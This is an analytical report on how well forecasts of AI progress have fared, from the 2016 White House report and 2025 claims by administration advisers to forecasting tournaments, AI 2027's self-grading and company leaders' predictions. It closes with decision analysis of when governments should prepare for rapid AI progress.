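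Accuracy also depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where expertise gave no advantage. A good record on six-month forecasts is therefore limited evidence about a forecast for the next two decades.

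fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* states that new forecasting methods have outdone even highly trained intelligence analysts. The comparison with classified reports supports this only weakly, given Mandel's objections. He adds that market traders choose their questions and can update whenever they like, whereas analysts have to answer what policymakers ask, by a deadline. People who join a market may also be better forecasters to begin with. He proposes a fairer test in which some analysts answer a set of questions by conventional methods while the market answers the same set.

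Mandel listed two American research programmes as ongoing in 2019: the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and FOCUS, which studied forecasts of what would have happened in different circumstances. He also described the classified market as a rare case of an intelligence service adopting such methods. His list is too old to show whether any of them still operates in 2026. Agencies can start without a large programme. Friedman needed about twenty minutes per class to run the survey, process the answers and give each official a personal score, and he has published the code.

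## Forecasts of AI progress and how they have fared

Most AI forecasts that have already come true or failed concern benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare AI systems. Nearly every forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive is still open. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary, and a stricter one gives a later date. Officials have made their boldest statements about AGI, where there are the fewest results to check them against.

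### The White House in 2016

On 12 October 2016 the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (covered the same day in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI*, 2016). The report described a consensus among private-sector experts that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades", and a committee of the National Science and Technology Council agreed. The passage appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI.

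"At least decades" means at least two, so the statement will fail if AGI arrives before October 2036. It cannot be confirmed until then.

The wording was already too strong for the evidence in the report, because officials had treated a middle estimate of the arrival date as a minimum. The report cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, then 24 years away. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 50 percent chance over 24 years implies a 44 percent chance over the first 20. A researcher who expected the annual chance to rise over time would give a lower figure, but not zero.

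The officials' view was common in the field. Sven Koenig, writing to the White House for a professional society of AI researchers, said most experts thought superhuman general AI was decades away and might never come. Some people disagreed at the time. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that the officials were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public.

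The officials concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified. If that was right, an error in the forecast would have done little harm. They also recommended research on longer-term capabilities, and MIRI called the report "very promising".

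The report even contained indicators of the kind that Devlin and Jervis wanted for Iran. Researchers at the White House workshops had suggested signs that AGI might be getting closer, such as a housecleaning robot as capable as a person, or a single method doing work that had previously needed several. Large language models have arguably met the second, since one kind of system now writes prose, computer code and mathematical proofs. But the signs had no dates attached, and nobody had agreed what the government should do if one appeared.

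### The White House in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. Sacks said these people had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. He thought the opposite was happening. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints his post.

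Sacks qualified this by writing that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was no guarantee that capabilities would stay spread among several companies. He had declared that forecasts of a take-off had already failed, but he had not ruled one out in the future.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that placed the take-off in 2027. Slow progress in 2025 could count against the scenario, but it was premature to treat the absence of a take-off in summer 2025 as a refutation.

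His more specific claims have fared better, though unevenly.

**The leading models were close together, and companies kept overtaking one another.** This has largely held. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* tracks the record score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, the record passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and then to OpenAI again. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the leading American company was zero to two months ahead. The forecasters' own scenario, *AI 2027*, had assumed a lead of three to nine months.

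Five major American companies were competing at the frontier, but OpenAI made seven of the nine record-holding models in that period and Google made the other two.

**Open models would have a major role.** An open model is one that anyone can download and run. The influential 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that such models would fade, and *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) calls this the essay's clearest error. Sacks's claim that open models offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost is harder to check, because he did not say how to measure a percentage of capability.

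The claim that AI still needed people to prompt it heavily and verify its work has become less accurate. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play in June 2026, and that AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions. People still chose the tasks, so these results do not contradict Sacks's separate remark that models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives.

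**The evidence so far is too thin to settle whether predictions of apocalyptic job losses were overhyped.** *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) cited a survey in which announced layoffs jumped 140 percent in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates", but that is one month of data. People with at most a year's experience made up about 7 percent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, down from 15 percent in 2023, but forecasters disagreed about whether AI or the wider economy was responsible.

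Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks, writing that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, quotes the post and objects that the claim depends on what "imminent" means. He considers the claim reasonable if Krishnan meant within six months or a year, but wrong if he meant within several years. Krishnan gave no date, so the claim can't be scored as a forecast.

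One disappointing product, GPT-5, was weak evidence either way. On Epoch AI's index, the record score rose by about 15 points a year both in the four months before GPT-5 and in the seven months after it. The passage of time alone is also weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, another gives it 1 percent, and an observer trusts them equally. A year without AGI should lower the observer's trust in the first forecaster only from 50 to 48 percent, and five such years should lower it to 38 percent.

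Officials could have left open how fast AI would progress, as the International AI Safety Report did in February 2026. The report, written by a large international group of experts, treated it as plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply.

By September 2026 Sacks was no longer the president's AI adviser, though he still co-chaired Trump's council on science and technology. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he called the alarm about AI "a panic", but he also said that the companies must make their products safe and that he thought the risks could be managed. This is more cautious than his 2025 post because it accepts that the risks exist.

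### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of them had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions.

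| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further out on each.

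The Olympiad result looks the worst. Taken alone, it could be bad luck, but the other three questions make that explanation less convincing. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the specialists' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so the true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between that ratio and the ratio for the Olympiad alone, which is less than 4 to 1.

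Forecasters in the same tournament greatly overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least thirty times as much of it as they did. So the forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they did not underestimate new technology in general.

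Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

### A panel that forecasts every month

In 2025 the institute began a three-year panel that regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. One of its questions now has a result that forecasters did not expect.

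Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score that any AI system would reach in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent only by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33 percent or more.

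The size of the surprise is uncertain. According to a reader's comment below the institute's article, this problem set had only 15 problems, so the experts' forecast of 14 percent amounted to about two. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, a score of five would be consistent with a true success rate of about 15 to 58 percent. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and a later set could be harder. The experts' forecast was too low, but this one score is not enough to establish that AI made five years' progress in a few weeks.

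A second forecast had almost come true before the panel's survey closed. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks, so their forecast could turn out too high only if progress almost stopped.

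The same survey asked about AGI under a demanding definition. The system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent chance and a median date of 2047.

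The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree at some point, which the experts thought only 80 percent likely. Accounting for this gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039, though readers could easily take the forecast as an even chance of AGI by 2050. The question is also about what future panelists will believe, which could differ from what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of an earlier question because of a similar confusion, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

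*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. One of the bolder forecasts was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, with the help of the company's Claude model. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams reported it in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, the event will have happened about fourteen years before 2040.

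### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The people in these surveys mostly expected less from AI than its developers did. Errors look different among people who expected a great deal.

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had a few years of experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

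| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
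| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters came very close on two benchmarks, were too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although the survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that someone who started from a better figure and assumed revenue would triple would still have forecast only about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

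They also put the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

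### AI 2027 and its slower pace

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, on its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

Progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace would also delay its later events. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed the take-off between the start and the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months away. At the slower pace, those periods become about 32 and 51 months, so the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

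The scenario's largest error was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The score reached only 74.5 percent. Participants in the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark. The two errors count as one piece of evidence, and faulty test problems may have contributed to both, though Epoch AI doubted that they explained why scores fell short of the survey's forecast. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

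The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The forecasters averaged within categories first, because seven of their fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent. They also found an error in their original publication's graph of coding ability. Progress ran at 66 percent of the pace shown in the mistaken graph, but at 104 percent of the pace their actual model predicted. So on this measure, the published forecast was too fast, but the model behind it was about right.

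Over 2025 the group moved its dates for advanced AI later. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved them slightly earlier again. Such revisions show what forecasters learned, but they do not count as hits or misses, because the event has not happened and its forecast date has not passed.

### What company leaders promised

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of all code within three to six months. Six months later, Mowshowitz estimated that AI was writing about 40 percent of all code, and 20 to 25 percent of the code that companies put into use. The forecast was clearly wrong. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei misjudged how quickly programmers would adopt the tools more than what the tools could do. That is plausible, but slow adoption does not excuse the error, because the forecast was about how much code AI would write.

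Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by August he was saying the term was not useful. His first statement gave no date, so it cannot be called a missed promise. But outsiders have less to test when a leader makes a large claim about AGI and then stops using the term.

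On 31 August 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that things were on track for "powerful AI" to be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Even after that deadline, people may disagree about whether a company *could have* built such a system. Other executives have used even vaguer language as the date approached. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", without saying when.

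Longer records of bold predictions are rare. Since 2018 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended with about ten forecasts for the following year, which its writers later grade publicly. Of 69 forecasts, they count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That 48 percent success rate could reflect perfect calibration, but the forecasts came without probabilities, so readers can't tell. The rate would be good if most people had given each forecast a one-in-four chance, but bad if the forecasts had seemed nearly certain.

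### Ten forecasts for 2026

*Hurtling through 2026* avoided that difficulty. In January 2026 it listed five pairs of tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, and gave the easier task in each pair about an 80 percent chance and the harder one about 20 percent. The table shows the scores on 13 August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
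| Organising | Arrange a child's party: unclear | Arrange a wedding for 100: far from it |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguable |

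The forecaster judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but the final results could still match the forecast probabilities almost exactly. Those probabilities implied that about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones would be completed by the end of December. By mid-August, three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones had been completed, and another easier task was close.

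The grading has weaknesses, since two AI models did much of it and disagreed about the children's party. The forecaster also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which the forecaster says tend to suit AI. In January, several people whose views the forecaster respects had called the predictions somewhat too bullish.

### Which way the errors run

Broad panels of experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, while Amodei and *AI 2027* overestimated AI progress, at least for 2025. These errors don't support a general rule that forecasters should expect faster or slower progress. Predicting faster progress would have helped the tournament's superforecasters but made *AI 2027* less accurate, just as a correction for overconfident officials would have made the cautious forecasts of Canadian intelligence analysts less accurate.

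Forecast accuracy also depends on what is being forecast. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected rapid progress were about right on several benchmarks but far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. *AI 2027* was too high on one coding benchmark and slightly low on revenue. Forecasting test scores, company sales and the arrival of AGI are different tasks, so a good record on one is limited evidence about the others. Even the benchmark record is small, because most of the scored questions cover only a few years and the same advances in language models affected many of them.

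Two of the studies tested whether near-term accuracy shows whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term catastrophic risks, including those from AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance. So far, the resolved forecasts do not show which group is right about AGI.

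The tournament will begin to test this in 2030 with a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent. If he has said so, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

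## How far the lessons apply to forecasts of AI progress

Warnings about AI often draw on past surprises in foreign policy. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They write that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms the events might take. They want officials to avoid the same mistake with AI.

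Set out as premises, the argument from history is:

1. Officials have repeatedly ruled out disruptive events that then happened.
2. Forecasts of AI progress are open to the same causes of error.
3. So officials should not rule out rapid AI progress.

### How well the premises hold

Officials have ruled out events that then happened, including some technological ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, recall that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence had expected. But a list of failures leaves out the correct dismissals. Langan Riekhof and Lin also mention cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could occur under ordinary conditions, and physicists who dismissed it were right.

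There is some evidence that AI forecasts share the causes of past failures. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shocked American policymakers. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that it did not shock most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress through publications and patents. Officials did not talk to those researchers often enough, much as the CIA's Iran analysts seldom spoke to academics in 1978. Outside observers had also assumed that better AI always requires better chips, but Chinese engineers wrote software that got more out of the chips they had. However, the surprise was about who could build advanced AI, so it is weaker evidence that officials misjudge how fast the best systems are improving.

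Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because a forecast can resemble a famous failure and still be correct. The argument also needs the premise that nobody has evidence strong enough to put the chance of rapid progress near zero. Current forecasts support that premise better than history does. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a roughly 20 percent chance that AGI, under a demanding definition, will exist by 2039. The panel may be wrong, but an official who puts the chance at zero needs a reason to think the panel is that far off.

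The conclusion is also modest, because it applies only to forecasts that rule AGI out. A forecaster who gives AGI either a 3 percent or a 60 percent chance of arriving within ten years has not done that.

### Errors that could recur

Forecasters of AI rely on assumptions that nobody has fully tested. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify one of the most important, which concerns whether developers can reach AGI by training systems like today's with more computing power and data. Many people who expect AGI by 2030 assume they can, while many who say it is decades away assume they cannot. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching systems that cost $10 billion or more to train. If these do well on unfamiliar kinds of problems as well as familiar ones, the case that current methods can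 lead to AGI becomes stronger.

A quiet period can also mislead, because people get used to gradual change, as the analysts working on Iran did in 1978. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years, but that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Officials may have been right to react little to each milestone, but an official who sees every result as only slightly better than the last could accept almost any amount of progress without revising a forecast.

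False alarms have made later warnings less persuasive in AI too. In an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. An official who knows this record has some reason to discount new warnings, as Israeli commanders had after the false alarm of spring 1973. But earlier forecasters had nothing like today's systems to study, so their failures are limited evidence about current forecasts.

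Officials may also watch for the wrong event. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the greatest danger may come from unplanned uses of a technology rather than from its arrival. Companies designed small quadcopter drones for photographers and hobbyists, but soldiers in Ukraine used them to direct artillery and drop grenades. A government that asks only when AGI will arrive could miss serious harm from a less capable system, much as Israeli commanders who prepared for a raid failed to anticipate an invasion.

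### What is different about AI

People disagree about what AGI is, so no observation would settle whether it had arrived in the way that photographs settled whether Soviet missiles were in Cuba. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) contrasts the definitions of two company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI proposes one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

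AGI also has no base rate. Analysts can count how often governments fall, but AGI has never arrived, so any estimate of its frequency depends on the starting year the analyst chooses. After n years without an event, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, puts the chance of m more years without it at (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI became a field of research, this gives a 12 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years. Counting from 2012, when the current methods began to spread, it gives 40 percent.

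Much of the evidence about AI is public, unlike the evidence about Iraq's weapons, because anyone can read research papers and try the released models. But laboratories keep some of the most useful evidence to themselves, such as records of how much of their own research AI now does, and they can also affect the public evidence. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Outsiders could not allow for this conflict of interest before they knew about it, although the access does not prove that OpenAI misused the problems.

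Salvaggio argues that investment in AI developers depends heavily on the promise of AGI, so they may gain from bold forecasts. But Sarma and colleagues think laboratories may also hesitate to share figures on how far AI is automating their research, partly because they fear regulation. Outsiders therefore cannot correct company claims by always discounting them.

Forecasts can also affect AI progress. A warning of invasion may prevent the attack, whereas a bold AI forecast may help make itself true by attracting money and staff. Gordon Moore predicted that computer chips would keep improving at a steady rate, and the industry adopted his prediction as a target. He called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

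The Iraq estimate shows the opposite error, certainty that a danger is real. Analysts in 2002 took missing evidence for concealment, and someone convinced that AGI is near could similarly explain disappointing public models by saying that the laboratories are hiding better ones. That could be true, and Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI greatly speeds up research inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. But disappointing models should still lower the forecaster's probability that AGI is near, at least slightly.

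### Why nobody can yet check AGI forecasts for calibration

Checking calibration takes many outcomes, and AGI's first arrival can happen only once. If 1,000 people each give a probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2030, a single outcome, which is not yet known, will resolve all their forecasts. Some forecasts will score better than others, but that one outcome cannot show whether any of the forecasters is well calibrated.

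Sarma and colleagues add that someone well calibrated on short-term, precise questions, such as a benchmark score next year, may be badly calibrated on distant, vague ones. There is no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI.

They recommend tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would show whose forecasts deserve more weight. This is a sensible start, but the 2022 tournament suggests that near-term accuracy may not identify the people who are right about AGI.

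For now, Sarma and colleagues trust the direction in which forecasts have moved more than any particular date. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards an earlier arrival, and they consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But the methods are less independent than that suggests, because the people who use them follow the same news and see the same benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may coincide. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's text. The researchers who checked it report no sign that the models' mistakes pushed the analysis in one direction.)

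### Planning for the worst, and the case against planning around AGI

Chorev and Predd's case for planning holds even if AGI is unlikely. National security leaders seldom choose their crises, so they need strategies they can adapt quickly, whether they expect much or little from AI. Sarma and colleagues compare this to planning for a war over Taiwan, which needs thorough preparation even if officials think it improbable. Some preparations, such as hiring experts who can test AI systems, would be useful even if AGI did not arrive until 2050.

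Critics reply that AGI is the wrong thing to plan around. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) calls it an arbitrary term, irrelevant to the main questions about how a country should develop and use AI, and argues that alarm about it brings AI labs more users, data and revenue. Salvaggio adds that the hope of AGI gives governments an excuse to postpone decisions, for example by using more energy now in the belief that a future machine will solve the climate crisis.

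Salvaggio also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The article's title says that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent. This goes further than the survey result, because a researcher can doubt that current methods are enough and still expect better ones soon.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A government can prepare for a model that helps people design dangerous pathogens without deciding whether that model is AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of separation, with security measures based on what AI systems can demonstrably do and help for workers based on measured effects on jobs and wages.

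The conflict is over money and attention. Poorly designed rules could burden small companies more than large ones, hamper the use of AI for defence, and discourage research, and nobody will be able to count the research that was never done. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that a possible catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of precaution. Estimating the cost of the precaution, the loss from the catastrophe and its probability at least lets people see when that reasoning has gone too far.

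### One decision at 0 and 5 percent

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a team that can test new AI systems for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. Preparing costs 1 unit. If AI advances rapidly in the next three years and the government is unprepared, it loses 50 units. Assuming preparation would prevent the whole loss, preparing is worthwhile if the chance of rapid progress is above 1/50, or 2 percent.

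An official who puts that chance at 0 percent expects to lose nothing by doing nothing, and so saves the cost of 1. An official who puts it at 5 percent expects to lose 2.5 by doing nothing, and so should prepare. The costs are invented, but 5 percent is not an extreme view. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, the expert panel's 20 percent by 2039 works out at about 5 percent for any three-year period. (Someone who expects the annual chance to rise would give the next three years less.)

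Officials who agree on these costs do not need to settle whether the chance is 5 percent or 50, because they should prepare in both cases. Their choice depends more on the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Preparing pays above | Choice at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | Prepare |
| Preparation prevents half the loss | 4% | Prepare |
| Preparation prevents a fifth of the loss | 10% | Do not prepare |
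| Preparation costs 3, including the harm done by poor rules | 6% | Do not prepare |
| Half the cost buys things worth having anyway | 1% | Prepare |

At 0 percent, the government should not prepare in any row. The most doubtful assumption is that preparation would prevent the loss. Sarma and colleagues think many preparations would not be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years, as some laboratory leaders expect. Preparation may therefore help least if AI progress is fastest.

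The government could also wait for a warning sign before preparing. Suppose the chance of rapid progress is 5 percent, and the sign also appears, as a false alarm, in 10 percent of the cases without rapid progress. If the sign gives enough time to prepare in 60 percent of the cases with rapid progress, waiting has an expected cost of 1.1, slightly worse than paying 1 to prepare now. If it does so in 80 percent of them, the expected cost falls to 0.6. The break-even point is about 65 percent. Nobody knows how reliable any warning sign of rapid AI progress would be, so a government that plans to wait is also forecasting the reliability of its warning signs.

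Comparing the cost of preparing with the expected loss is less useful when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss would be 5,000 times the cost of preparing, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.02 percent, and no forecaster can reliably tell a 0.02 percent chance from a 0.002 percent chance. The answer then depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the loss. Officials would do better to ask what other harm the same money could prevent.

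### Rewriting "AGI is decades away"

A minister who reads that "AGI is decades away" cannot tell whether the writer means a 1 percent or a 15 percent chance of it in the next ten years. If AGI does not arrive, nobody can confirm the forecast before the late 2040s. A forecast that others can score needs a definition of AGI, dates, probabilities and someone to judge the results.

The example below uses the demanding definition of AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel. The questions about software and research adapt two warning signs that Sarma and colleagues suggest. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the views of a forecaster who thinks AGI is probably decades away.

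| Question | Deadline (31 December) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system complete, without help, at least half of a set of software projects that take a skilled person two weeks or more? | 2027 | 24% |
| Will outside auditors find that AI does more than half of the research work at any leading AI company? | 2028 | 15% |
| Will American labour productivity grow by more than 4 percent in each of two consecutive years? | 2030 | 5% |
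| Will most members of a named expert panel agree that AGI exists? | 2036 | 10% |
| The same question about AGI | 2046 | 30% |

The software question needs an independent evaluator who keeps the projects secret from developers and tests the same model customers can use. Meta once submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released.

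The forecaster should also state in advance how the early answers will change the later probabilities, which the analysts working on Iran in 1978 did not do. Suppose the forecaster thinks AI has a 60 percent chance of reaching the software milestone by the end of 2027 if AGI arrives by 2036, and a 20 percent chance if it does not. Reaching the milestone should raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 10 to 25 percent, and missing it should lower the probability to about 5 percent. A larger programme that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 50 is worthwhile only if the probability of AGI by 2036 is above 20 percent, so it would become worthwhile if AI reached the milestone.

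Sarma and colleagues caution against letting milestones trigger policies automatically, because people dispute what a result means and the right response depends on circumstances. The forecaster here commits only to revising a probability, which leaves the choice of policy open.

The same questions test people who expect rapid progress. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive by 2029 should give the software milestone a probability near 100 percent, and should become much less confident if AI misses it.

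### Official bodies that forecast AI in 2026

U.S. law requires the Pentagon to study forecasts of AGI. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence law, gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to create the committee, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The committee must meet at least every three months, analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, and assess what adversaries may be developing.

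Lawfare describes the committee's job as forecasting AI development, but the wording would also let its members review other people's forecasts without making their own. Congress did not define AGI in that section of the law or ask for probabilities. Most of the members it named are senior Pentagon officials and military officers, though the secretary may add people from defence innovation centres. After DeepSeek, the committee would benefit from regular contact with outside researchers.

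An amendment proposed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have given the Pentagon a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security.

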